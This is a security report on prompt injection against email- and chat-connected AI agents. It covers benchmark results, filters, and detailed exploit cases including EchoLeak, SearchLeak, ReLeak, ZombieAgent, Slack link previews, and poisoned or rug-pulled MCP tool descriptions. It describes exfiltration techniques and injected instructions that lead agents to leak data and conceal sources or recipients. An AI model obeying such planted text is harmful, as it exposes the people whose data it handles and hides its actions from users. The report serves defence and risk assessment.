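In the second phase, from March to April 2025, the organisers strengthened the defences and added a list that blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini, which was the best result for defenders in the contest. However, this phase left out the two levels in which the assistant searched the mailbox, including the one where an attack had to make it find and leak a figure.

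Abdelnabi and colleagues also replayed attacks from the contest against models that had not been part of it. OpenAI's GPT-5 made the unauthorised call in 22.8% of cases, after scoring at most 0.2% on earlier tests of agents. The rate for Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, rose from under 5% on existing benchmarks to 32%. These rates don't estimate how often a random hostile email would work, because participants had refined the attacks over weeks and the replays counted an unauthorised tool call alone as a success. But they show that a good score on AgentDojo was little evidence of how a model would handle realistic email.

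### Results for models released in 2026

Newer models resist these attacks much better than the models of 2025. The most widely reported figures come from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests and turns the best attacks into a benchmark. The benchmark covers coding, tool use and computer use, in which the agent operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard. The attacks are meant to make the agent leak or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. They are run in test scenarios, not in a company's live accounts.

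Anthropic reports testing 1,804 of these attacks in 37 scenarios. Against Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. For tool use, the category closest to an agent with mail and chat connectors, the rate after fifteen attempts was 0.0%. Most of the successes came from computer use, where the rate was 4.1%. Anthropic ran the test without its filters for prompt injection but with its filters for dangerous requests, which redirected requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 in 23% of runs. This made almost no difference to the success rate.

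OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, reports a rate of 8.5% after fifteen attempts, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used a set of 1,810 attacks and tested the model with safeguards switched on, so the two companies' numbers are not exactly comparable. On OpenAI's own tests of instructions hidden in outside content, the attack success rate per attempt fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI has dropped an older test called "Connectors" because recent models had stopped failing it, so a company that wants to connect its email has no separate figure for connectors.

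Benchmark scores also go out of date quickly. When Claude Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts. In Anthropic's September results, the same model scored 4.8%, and Claude Fable 5 rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported set in the meantime. The rates most likely rose because the new attacks were better, although other details of the test may also have changed.

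The Decoder also reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios run with Anthropic's own software. That is a strong result, but a test of this size can miss a rare weakness. If one scenario in fifty were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would include none of the vulnerable ones about 7% of the time.

Filters that pass fixed tests generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them. Anthropic acknowledges this and also publishes results from a second kind of test. Gray Swan trains an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, and the attacker then gets 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. The table compares these results with those from the fixed benchmark, for models that reason before answering. The filters in the last column scan tool results for injected instructions.

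| Model | Fixed attacks, success within 15 attempts | Trained attacker, success per attempt | Scenarios breached within 200 attempts | The same with filters on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 has the best score of the three on the fixed attacks, but the trained attacker succeeded against it more than three times as often as against Opus 5. A company that chose a model by the fixed-attack scores alone could easily pick the weaker one for its purpose. The comparison is limited because the trained attacker worked only on coding tasks and practised on the test scenarios. Anthropic calls this setting deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and each failed attempt gives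 the target another chance to notice them.

### What training and filters achieve

Developers do not promise to eliminate prompt injection. The Decoder notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Developers argue that training and filters lower attackers' success rate enough that attacks take a lot of effort, and the measurements support much of this argument.

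OpenAI trains the model itself to resist injections while still completing legitimate tasks, using successful injections found by an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The drop from 3.77% to 0.21% followed this kind of training. Half of the improvement could in principle come from familiarity with GPT-Red's style, since the test also used GPT-Red, but the smaller gain on Gray Swan's attacks suggests that a substantial part of the improvement carries over to attacks by people.

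Filters work outside the model, and LLMail-Inject tested several kinds side by side:

- **A text classifier** reads an email and estimates whether it contains an injection. It is cheap, but in the replays it caught only 60% to 68% of the attacks from the first phase and under half of those from the second.
- **A judging model** is a second language model that looks for injections. It caught 99.4% and then 96.5%, at a much higher cost, because it has to read everything the agent reads.
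- **An activation probe** compares the model's internal state before and after it reads the email, to detect whether its task has changed. The best version caught 99.8% of the second-phase attacks.
- **Spotlighting** changes the appearance of outside text, for example by replacing the spaces with a random string, and tells the model not to obey anything marked in this way. It almost completely stopped attacks on Phi-3 when there were many emails, possibly because the small model could no longer read them properly.

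Filters also flag harmless emails by mistake. The organisers set theirs to flag fewer than 5% of them. If an employee receives 100 emails a day, a filter just under that limit would still withhold several legitimate messages from the agent each day, and an administrator who gets complaints may loosen the setting.

In Anthropic's coding test, filters cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 9.26% to 2.05% for Fable 5.1 and from 2.68% to 0.39% for Opus 5. Anthropic runs these filters in many of its own products. A company that uses the same model through another vendor's host may not get them and should ask the vendor.

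Anthropic's coding product also checks outgoing actions and blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attacker would have to beat this check and the filter on incoming content independently. Layers help, but an attack that beats one defence may be more likely to beat the next. On the hardest level of LLMail-Inject, 60%, 44%, 53% and 32% of teams beat the four defences separately. If success against each were independent, about 4% of teams would have beaten all four together, but 17% did. Skilled teams are good at beating every kind of defence, and a single email can get past several filters because it reads like normal business correspondence.

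### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker can send more than one message. Suppose each has a 1% chance of working and the outcomes are independent, so that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. Each message fails with probability 0.99, and 100 messages all fail with probability 0.99^100, which is about 0.37. The chance that at least one works is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

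For a success rate *p* and *n* messages, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. It gives the following results:

| Chance per message | 10 messages | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

On these assumptions, if a model becomes ten times more resistant, the attacker needs ten times as many messages. Email is cheap to send, and Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. If a support bot answers every ticket, the attacker may not need more than one inbox, because they can keep writing to the same bot.

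But real attempts are not independent. Suppose one in every 100 possible wordings always works against a particular agent and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it to 100 employees with identical agents has a 1% chance of success, not 63%, but if the wording works, all 100 agents follow the instruction. An attacker who sends 100 different wordings, each picked at random, has a 63% chance that at least one works. Actual models fall between these two cases, since they vary from one run to the next but also share weaknesses.

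Estimates that treat each attempt as independent are roughly right for a few attempts but far too high for many, because in some scenarios almost every attack fails. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Similarly, at 2.05% per attempt, 200 independent attempts should have breached about 39 of the 40 coding scenarios tested on Fable 5.1 with filters on, but the attacker breached 18.

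Whether an attack succeeds can depend more on the setting than on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the same model was operating a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Attackers can learn from repeated attempts. Teams in LLMail-Inject failed hundreds of times before finding an email that worked, which they could then adapt for other levels. Their success rate averaged below 1% over the whole contest, but it was presumably much higher for the next email after a breakthrough. Defenders can learn from the attempts as well. A run of strange tickets from one customer may lead someone to block the account, and a developer who hears of an attack can train the next model on it.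 Failed attempts carried no penalty in the contest, so it probably overstates how long a real attacker could continue unnoticed.

For these reasons, a company can't calculate its own risk by multiplying a published rate by the number of emails it receives. TechRepublic makes the same point about OpenAI's percentages, which measure how often attempts succeeded in test environments, not the probability of a breach. Most incoming emails are not attacks, and nobody has published a reliable count of those that are.

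The figures are more useful for comparing products, provided the company asks the vendor how the tests were set up. If outsiders can submit unlimited tickets, the success rate for a single attempt is a poor guide, and the share of scenarios breached after many attempts is more informative. Ideally, the tested agent used mail or chat tools and ran with the same filters the company will have.

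## How data leaves through the agent's outbound actions

A prompt injection that gets past the model and its filters can leak data only if the data has a way out of the company. Data can leave through an agent in three ways. In deliberate sending, the agent calls a tool for delivering information, such as one that sends email. In automatic fetching, a browser or server loads an image or a link preview from a web address that contains the data. In a read request, the agent looks something up on an outside server, which receives the search terms and any data in them.

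| Kind of exit | Examples | What carries the data | What contacts the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sending | Email, forwarding rule, chat post, calendar invitation, ticket reply, file-sharing link | The message, or new access to a file | The mail, chat, calendar, tracker or file service |
| Automatic fetching | Image in an answer, preview of a link | The web address | The employee's browser, or a service's own servers |
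| Read request | Web search, opening a page, query to another company's database | The search terms or the web address | The host, an MCP server or a service behind it |

An administrator can usually recognise a sending tool by its name. The other two kinds are harder to find in a list of tools, and they account for most of the leaks that researchers have documented in detail.

### Tools that send

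Email is the simplest way for data to leave. The tool takes recipients, a subject, a body and sometimes attachments, and the attacker needs the model to fill in one outside address. The address can go in the copy field of an email the employee did ask for, where someone approving it in a hurry may miss it. A malicious server can also add a hidden recipient after the model has made a legitimate call, as the postmark-mcp server did.

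A single call that creates a forwarding rule can leak more data than one that sends an email. The rule is a mailbox setting, so the mail service keeps copying new messages to the outside address even after the conversation ends or the agent is disconnected. A host that asks for approval may describe the call as a settings change, which sounds less serious than sending an email.

Calendar invitations are easy to overlook because people think of them as scheduling. Everyone on the guest list can see the title, description and attachments, and the calendar service usually emails each guest a copy. Chat posts and ticket replies expose data to anyone who can read the channel or ticket, as in the Atlassian demonstration. In many chat services, a guest who joins a channel next month can also read what the agent posted today.

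Unlike most outbound actions, sharing a link exposes a file without sending its contents. The tool call may contain only the file's identifier and a new permission, such as "anyone with the link can view". If the agent shares the file with a named outside account, the service typically emails the link to that person. Otherwise, the attacker needs another outbound channel to get the link. The access lasts until someone revokes it and includes later versions of the file.

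All these tools can leak data by accident, for example when the agent picks the wrong contact from two people with the same first name. Human approval works best for these tools because the host can show the employee the recipient and the content before any data leaves.

### How a web address carries data

Whenever a browser requests an image, it sends the image's full address to the server that hosts it, and the server normally records the address in a log. The address may include extra text after a question mark. If an attacker runs the site in this invented example, the log tells them the price in a confidential offer:

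```
https://images.example/logo.png?note=offer-4.2m
```

Many AI applications display the model's answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. If a prompt injection causes the model to include an image whose address points to an attacker's server and contains company data, the employee's browser may request the image, and so send the data, as soon as the answer appears. The server can return a real logo, so nothing looks broken. An ordinary link with the same address leaks nothing until someone clicks it. By June 2025 Willison had seen attacks of this general type in a dozen products.

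This only requires the model to write text. The model does not call a tool to load the image, so a host that asks for approval before every tool call would not ask the user to approve it.

### The Slack MCP server and link previews

Chat services make similar requests from their own servers. When someone posts a link in Slack, Slack can open the page to build a preview, a process it calls unfurling. According to Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*, published on a security researcher's blog, these previews allowed data to leak through the Slack MCP server that Anthropic had released as a reference example when it introduced MCP.

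In one demonstration, a user asked Claude Desktop to analyse a document and post a summary for the team. The document contained an instruction to read the latest message in a different channel and put its text into a link in the post. The agent followed the instruction and posted the link in a private channel. Slack's servers then opened the link to make a preview, which sent the message to the researcher's web server without any colleague having to click on it.

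In the second demonstration, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, read a source file that contained instructions in invisible characters. It then took a secret key from a settings file on the developer's computer and leaked it through a Slack post in the same way. Anything the agent can read can therefore leave through the chat connector, even if it was never in Slack. If the link in the post points to an image, several of Slack's programs request the image, so the data leaves more than once.

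The server has a setting that restricts posting to a single private channel, but it doesn't limit which addresses Slack opens when it builds a preview. Data could therefore still leak through a preview if an administrator lets the agent post without approval, as they might reasonably do when only colleagues can read the channel.

Embrace The Red reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the server two days later, possibly for unrelated reasons, and did not plan to fix security flaws in its archived servers. An installed copy therefore remains vulnerable unless its owner has changed the code. The package still had more than 14,000 downloads a week at the time, so Embrace The Red estimated that there might be tens of thousands of vulnerable installations. That estimate is loose because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

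The fix is two settings that tell Slack not to preview links or media in the agent's posts. Embrace The Red tested them and the previews stopped. Other developers can copy archived code with or without the fix, so a company should test whichever Slack server it uses. The company can have the agent post a link to a web page the company controls, then check that page's log for a visit from Slack.

### EchoLeak, June 2025

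The most closely studied cases of automatic fetching concern Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is a built-in assistant, not an MCP server. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the research group Aim Labs found the first of these cases, listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2025-32711.

The attacker sent one email. Copilot answers a question by searching the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats and passing the relevant passages to the model. The employee did not have to open the email, only ask a question that led Copilot to retrieve it. To make this likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on onboarding, leave and other topics staff often ask about, and repeated the instructions to Copilot in each section.

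The email then got past four safeguards:

1. **Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions.** The researchers addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let the email through.
2. **The removal of outside links.** Copilot deleted links to outside websites from its answers, but it did not recognise a less common way of writing them in Markdown. The same gap applied to images.
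3. **The list of permitted image sources.** Microsoft's page told the browser to load images only from nearly 30 listed addresses, almost all of them Microsoft services. One of these, in Microsoft Teams, would fetch content from any other site on request. The browser contacted Teams, as the list allowed, and Teams passed the data on to the attacker's server.
4. **Copilot's list of sources.** The email told its "recipient" not to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the answer.

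The researchers first found a route through SharePoint, but it required the employee to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site. They kept searching the permitted sources until they found the Teams address, which required no action from the employee.

They also didn't need to know what the mailbox contained, because they used the email to tell the model to select the most sensitive information in its context. Anything in that context could leak, including the chat history and every document Copilot had retrieved for the question.

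Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation causes the model to use data from inside it, and argues that an outside email should not be able to do this. A strict ban would be hard to apply because employees want the agent to answer some outside requests, such as a supplier's question about order numbers. A scope violation is more useful as a warning sign that a host could check for before it displays or sends anything.

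The academic case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls the attack the first real-world zero-click prompt injection against a production system. Embrace The Red, writing at about the same time, counted many zero-click leaks in AI applications over the previous two years. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Ravia's claim covers only major applications and attacks that need no specific user action.

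Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft made the change on its own servers and told customers they did not need to act, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Customers could have done little before then either, because Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

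Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports, more cautiously, that Microsoft had found no evidence of real attacks. Microsoft was well placed to look for attacks because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams servers. A customer would have found it much harder to check, since the email could sit unread in the mailbox and Copilot would not have named it as a source.

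### SearchLeak, June 2026

A year later, the data security company Varonis disclosed a leak in the enterprise search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot. This case again involved a built-in assistant, not an MCP server. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists login codes, emails and meeting details among the data an attacker could take.

This time the attacker sent a link, which the employee had to click once. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, but its address contained the attacker's instructions where the search terms normally go. Copilot treated them as the employee's own request. Because the instructions reached Copilot through the clicked link, an organisation could still have been vulnerable even if it had kept every outside email away from Copilot.

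The attack also relied on two older kinds of web flaw, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) and TechRadar. One was a race condition, in which the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first. The browser could load an image before the page had finished removing unsafe content from Copilot's answer. The other was in Microsoft's Bing, which an attacker could make fetch an outside address. Like Teams in EchoLeak, Bing was a site the browser trusted that would pass the request on.

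Microsoft fixed the flaw in early June. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) reproduces the record, which is dated 4 June. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) lists the exploit status as "Not Exploited".

The severity scores for this flaw are a poor guide to what it could do. Microsoft gave it 6.5 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), while TechRadar reported a rating of 10. The 6.5 and 7.5 scores differ only on whether the victim has to do something, which Lutra Security's copy lists as required and STAR Labs' copy lists as not required. The attack needed a click, so 6.5 follows the scoring rules, and Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft cited the click as its reason. But a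 company that sorts flaws by score would have placed this one far below EchoLeak, which had 9.3, although both could expose confidential mail and files.

Taler had used a similar one-click technique against Copilot Personal, the consumer version, in an attack called Reprompt. Varonis reported it to Microsoft in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. As The Next Web points out, SearchLeak worked despite the enterprise product's extra guardrails. Varonis found another leak in Copilot that summer, which it called CoSnitch. CoSnitch combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's memory, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*.

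### ReLeak, December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the group that found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Like EchoLeak, they target a built-in assistant, not an MCP server.

The attacker again sent an email, and Copilot retrieved it while answering an ordinary question. Microsoft's defences against injected instructions failed to block any of the three attacks, according to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. The attacks differ in how the data left:

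| Route | How the data left | Identifier | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | Code that Copilot ran sent it straight to an outside server | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |
| Generated file | Microsoft's servers processed a new document with a link in it | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Image | Bing fetched an image for the employee's browser | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |

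The image route resembles SearchLeak but doesn't require a click. Bing had been the relay in June, and it was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025. Either the June repair did not cover every way of making Bing fetch an outside address, or the researchers found a new one. A list of trusted sites protects data only if none of those sites will forward a request to an unlisted site, and large companies such as Microsoft run many services that fetch content for users.

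In the generated-file route, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with confidential data in its address. Microsoft's background processing later accessed the file, and this leaked the data. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. Closing the chat would not have stopped the leak. Browser restrictions would not have stopped it either, because the request came from Microsoft's servers.

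The code interpreter runs short Python programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, allows no network traffic in or out. The researchers broke the isolation and sent data directly to their own server. In effect this was deliberate sending, through a tool that an administrator would probably have assumed could only do calculations. Microsoft's severity score for the flaw rose from 7.4 to 8.6. Agents that companies build with Copilot Studio or Agent Builder can use the same interpreter, but Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed the flaw in them.

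Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so Microsoft took between 28 and 50 days to fix the code interpreter and between 87 and 109 days to fix the image route. Customers had no fix to install because all three repairs were on Microsoft's side.

Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published. Cato sees only part of the traffic, so this is weaker evidence than a search of Microsoft's own logs would be. Two of the three entries in the public catalogue were still empty then.

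According to Faisal, Cato said that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak. Cato is a security vendor and benefits from this view, but the return of Bing as a relay supports it. To Microsoft's credit, attacks now take more work to find. However, criminals can use AI agents for that work, as Cato's researchers did to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt.

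Microsoft has fixed the individual flaws in its products, but other hosts face the same design problem. Each has to decide which images to load and which links to show, and an MCP mail server that returns a hostile email gives the model the same text that Copilot received. MCP also adds ways for data to leave that the host's developer doesn't control, such as Slack's previews. Fixes are less certain too, because Microsoft could protect every Copilot customer with one change on its servers, whereas each owner of a local MCP server has to update it, and Anthropic's Slack server had no official update to install.

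### Read requests and ZombieAgent

Even without an attack, a tool that only retrieves information can leak data through the queries it sends. If the agent searches the web or a supplier's catalogue, the search terms go outside the organisation. For example, if an employee working on a secret takeover asks the agent whether the target company has any lawsuits pending, the agent's web search reveals to the search provider which company the employer is interested in.

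An attacker can extract confidential data by telling the agent to use it as search terms on a site the attacker runs. Opening a web page can also leak data, because the page's address can contain it, just as an image's address can. Neither action sends a message or changes a record, so both may be labelled harmless in a tool list.

One defence is for the host to let the agent open a web address only if it appeared in exactly that form in an email or on a page, so the model cannot add data to it. OpenAI adopted this kind of rule in ChatGPT after an earlier attack by the security company Radware. In January 2026, Radware published ZombieAgent, an attack that got around the rule. It targeted OpenAI's own connectors rather than a separate MCP server, but the method would apply to any agent that reads email and opens web pages.

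The attacker supplied a fixed set of addresses in advance, one for each character. The injected instructions told ChatGPT to open the addresses that spelled out the data, one after another. ChatGPT did not alter any address, but the attacker learned the data from which addresses it opened and in what order. OpenAI fixed the flaw in December 2025, before Radware published its findings.

Each request carries more information when there are more addresses to choose from. With *k* addresses, one request carries log₂ *k* bits. Ten addresses, one per digit, can leak a six-digit login code in six requests. With two addresses, each request carries one bit, and the same code takes 20 requests, because there are a million possible codes and 2^20 is just over a million. A yes-or-no fact, such as whether the board has approved a takeover, takes one request.

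Limiting the agent to fixed addresses slows an attacker down. Leaking a 2,000-character email at one character per request takes 2,000 requests, which should stand out in a log, and the model may make mistakes along the way. The rule therefore protects long documents reasonably well, but it gives very little protection to short items such as passwords, login codes and prices.

### Whether read-only access is safe

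The attacks described so far offer a rough test of whether read-only access stops an agent from leaking mail and files. Based on how each attack worked, the table gives its likely result if the agent had been able to read the company's systems but not change them or post in them.

| Attack | Would read-only access have stopped it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Atlassian ticket | Yes | The agent could not have added the comment |
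| Slack MCP server | Yes | The agent could not have posted the link |
| EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak's image route | No | The data left in an image in the answer |
| ReLeak's generated file | Probably | Copilot had to save a document |
| ReLeak's code interpreter | No | The code ran in Copilot's own sandbox |
| ZombieAgent | No | Opening a web page counts as reading |

Read-only access is therefore worth having, because it prevents an attacker from using the agent to create forwarding rules or sharing links, send email, or delete or alter records. But it limits only what the agent can change in the connected service, and several of these leaks depended on what the host displayed or what else the agent could open.

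A read-only leak can also enable an attacker to take actions. For example, SearchLeak could expose a login code, and an attacker who already has the employee's password may be able to use that code to sign in and act directly, without being limited by the agent's permissions.

A company also has to check whether "read-only" describes an OAuth scope or a tool annotation. The mail service enforces a read-only scope by refusing any request to send. A read-only annotation is the server developer's own description of the tool, and it doesn't cover where the tool sends its search terms. A web search tool can therefore be accurately labelled read-only and still let company data out through those terms.

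The claim is nearly true under stricter conditions, where the host loads no outside images or previews, shows no clickable links to outside sites, and offers the agent no tool that contacts an outside server. An attacker would then have to work through the employee, for example by planting a false instruction in the summary and hoping the employee sends the data by hand.

### Why data-loss tools may miss the leak

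A leak through an agent can avoid each of the checks that conventional data loss prevention (DLP) tools make. These tools inspect files on employees' computers, traffic leaving the company's network and outgoing email. They look for sensitivity labels, copies of registered documents, suspicious destinations and known patterns such as card numbers.

The data may never cross the company's network. A remote MCP server passes mail from one cloud service to another. In the Slack demonstration, the request that leaked the message came from Slack, and in ReLeak's generated-file route it came from Microsoft. Monitoring the office network or the employee's laptop would have shown an ordinary conversation with an approved assistant.

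The agent also acts through a legitimate account. Security teams often detect stolen accounts by a login from an unusual country or an unfamiliar device. A redirected agent uses the employee's own token, so a search for last month's contracts looks the same in the mail service's records whether the employee requested it or instructions in a stranger's email triggered it.

The destination may also look trustworthy. SearchLeak's link pointed to a real Microsoft domain, and the browser's outgoing request went to Bing. The Hacker News considers such a link unlikely to trigger phishing filters, and a company whose staff use Microsoft 365 can hardly block either domain. In Reprompt, the attack on the consumer version of Copilot, the attacker's server sent later instructions after the first click, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, so inspecting the link did not reveal what the attacker would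 ask for.

The model can also change the form of the data. A tool that recognises a registered contract by its exact wording may not recognise a two-sentence summary or a translation, and it has almost nothing to match when the data leaves one character at a time. Sharing links avoid content inspection because the request contains none of the shared content.

DLP tools still catch some leaks. An email the agent sends through the company's mail service normally passes the same outgoing checks as an employee's email, so a spreadsheet full of card numbers may be blocked. Rules that keep labelled documents out of the model's context leave the outbound routes open but reduce what an attacker can reach, provided the host enforces the labels. EchoLeak, for example, could take only what was in the context.

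To reconstruct a leak, investigators need records from several places. The mail service's records can show which messages the agent read, and the host's can show what the model wrote and which tools it called. A request for an image or a preview may appear only in the logs of the browser, Slack or Microsoft. In the Slack demonstration, the post was evidence because the stolen message was visible in the link's address. In ReLeak's generated-file route, investigators would have to examine a document that the employee may not know exists.

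## Malicious servers and tools that change after approval

The developer of an MCP server can put instructions in its tool descriptions, which the host adds to the model's context when it connects to the server. This is easier than planting instructions in an email as an outsider, which works only if the agent retrieves the email. The developer can also rewrite the descriptions, or the code behind the tools, after a company has approved the server.

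### Why a description matters before anyone calls the tool

The context includes descriptions of tools that the employee may never use. Claude's desktop application fetches these descriptions again each time it starts, as Embrace The Red's *MCP* explains.

The security company Trail of Bits, in *Jumping the line* (2025), calls tool poisoning "line jumping" because it takes effect before any tool call. In its example, a tool's description falsely claimed that every command on the user's computer needed a certain prefix. The prefix would have opened the user's home folder to every account on the machine. The applications Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop, added the prefix to commands they ran with other tools.

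The user in this example approves calls to trusted tools and never gets a chance to refuse the poisoned one. The host keeps its connections to different servers separate, so one server cannot read another's traffic. But the descriptions from all the servers enter the same context, so the model can act on one server's text while using another server's tool.

*MCP Security Notification* (2025), published on 1 April by the AI security company Invariant Labs, demonstrated what the company calls shadowing, in which a malicious server's tool description changes how an agent uses a trusted server. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that sends email and a malicious one with a tool for adding numbers. The tool's description contained a claim that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address first. When the user asked Cursor to email someone, it sent the email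 to the attacker and did not mention the change.

The mail server in that experiment worked correctly and would have passed a review. The adding tool had no permission to access email and didn't need it, because the agent already had that permission. OAuth scopes therefore limit what a malicious server can do directly, but not what its text can cause the agent to do with other tools.

### The WhatsApp demonstration, April 2025

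Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined shadowing with a change after approval, known as a rug pull. The agent had access to a genuine WhatsApp server and to a second server with one tool, which returned a random fact of the day. The attack took three steps:

1. When the second server first started, it returned a harmless description, which the user could read and approve.
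2. On its second start, it returned a different description under the same tool name. This one contained instructions to replace the recipient of any WhatsApp message with the attacker's number and to append the chat history the agent had retrieved earlier.
3. The user asked the agent to send a message. The model called the genuine WhatsApp tool with the attacker's number and the added history.

The agent never called the fact tool, and the stolen messages did not pass through the malicious server. WhatsApp's encryption did not protect them because the agent had addressed the message containing them to the attacker. Isolating the malicious server from the rest of the computer would not have prevented the theft either, because the server only had to return text.

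The application asked the user to confirm the message, but the window showed a bare phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The chat history was far off to the right, with no visible scrollbar, though a careful user could have found it by scrolling. According to Invariant Labs, some applications showed users a tool's description at first but did not notify them when it changed.

Invariant Labs, which was promoting its own protective software, does not report how often the attack worked. The attack leaked only chat history already in the agent's context. A real attack of this design would still be difficult to investigate, because a server can return the hostile description only to certain users or for a short time.

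On 9 April, Invariant Labs added a version of the attack that used only a WhatsApp message containing an injection, with no malicious server. It leaked the user's contacts, but the researchers had to adapt the wording and found the attack somewhat harder to carry out. They suggest that models may give less authority to tool results than to tool descriptions. If so, the same injected text would be more dangerous in a tool description than in an email from a stranger.

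### postmark-mcp, September 2025

The security company Koi describes postmark-mcp as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark is an email delivery service. A developer with no connection to Postmark copied its MCP server's code and published the copy under the same name on npm, a public registry of software packages.

Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked normally. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, also identifies 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

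This attack needed no prompt injection. The model chose the right tool and the right recipient, and the server added the hidden recipient afterwards. If the host had asked the employee to approve the call, the employee would have seen a correct email, and a model that resisted every injection would still have sent it.

The number of organisations that lost mail is unclear. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and counted each of these as one organisation, giving 300. At 10 to 50 emails a day each, that is 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. But Paubox, an email security company, reports 1,643 downloads in total, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, only two days before the malicious version.

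These figures are compatible if the package was online for little more than a week, but then it would have had hardly any time to become the trusted part of daily work that Koi describes. Some downloads were of harmless versions, and others probably came from automated systems or repeat installations at the same company, so the number of affected organisations could be far below 300. Neither Koi nor Postmark names a victim, and Koi, which sells protection against such packages, calls its own figures guesswork.

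The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted them, but installed copies kept running. Koi advises companies to search their mail logs for the hidden recipient and replace any passwords or keys they sent by email.

Postmark said that it had no involvement and had not published its server on npm before the incident. A company that checked Postmark's documentation would not have found the package and could have rejected it at version 1.0.0. That check doesn't help when someone compromises a vendor's genuine package. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists versions 2.4.10 to 2.4.12 of an MCP server from Postman, an unrelated maker of developer tools, as malicious. The November 2025 entry links to reports on Shai-Hulud, an attack that compromised several well-known npm packages.

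### Microsoft's disclosure of 30 June 2026

Microsoft (2026) describes how a changed tool description could affect a finance team. The team connected MCP servers to an agent it built in Copilot Studio, not to the built-in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The agent can read a list of approved suppliers and use Outlook. It also checks the bank details on invoices through another company's MCP server, which the team approved without a separate security review.

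A developer then updates the invoice server. The tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same, but its description now includes an instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to the call, supposedly to detect fraud. If the configuration doesn't require fresh approval, the change takes effect immediately. The next time an analyst asks about a supplier, the agent uses the analyst's permissions to collect the invoices and sends the invoice summary to the server. The server returns a believable answer and passes the invoice summary to the attacker.

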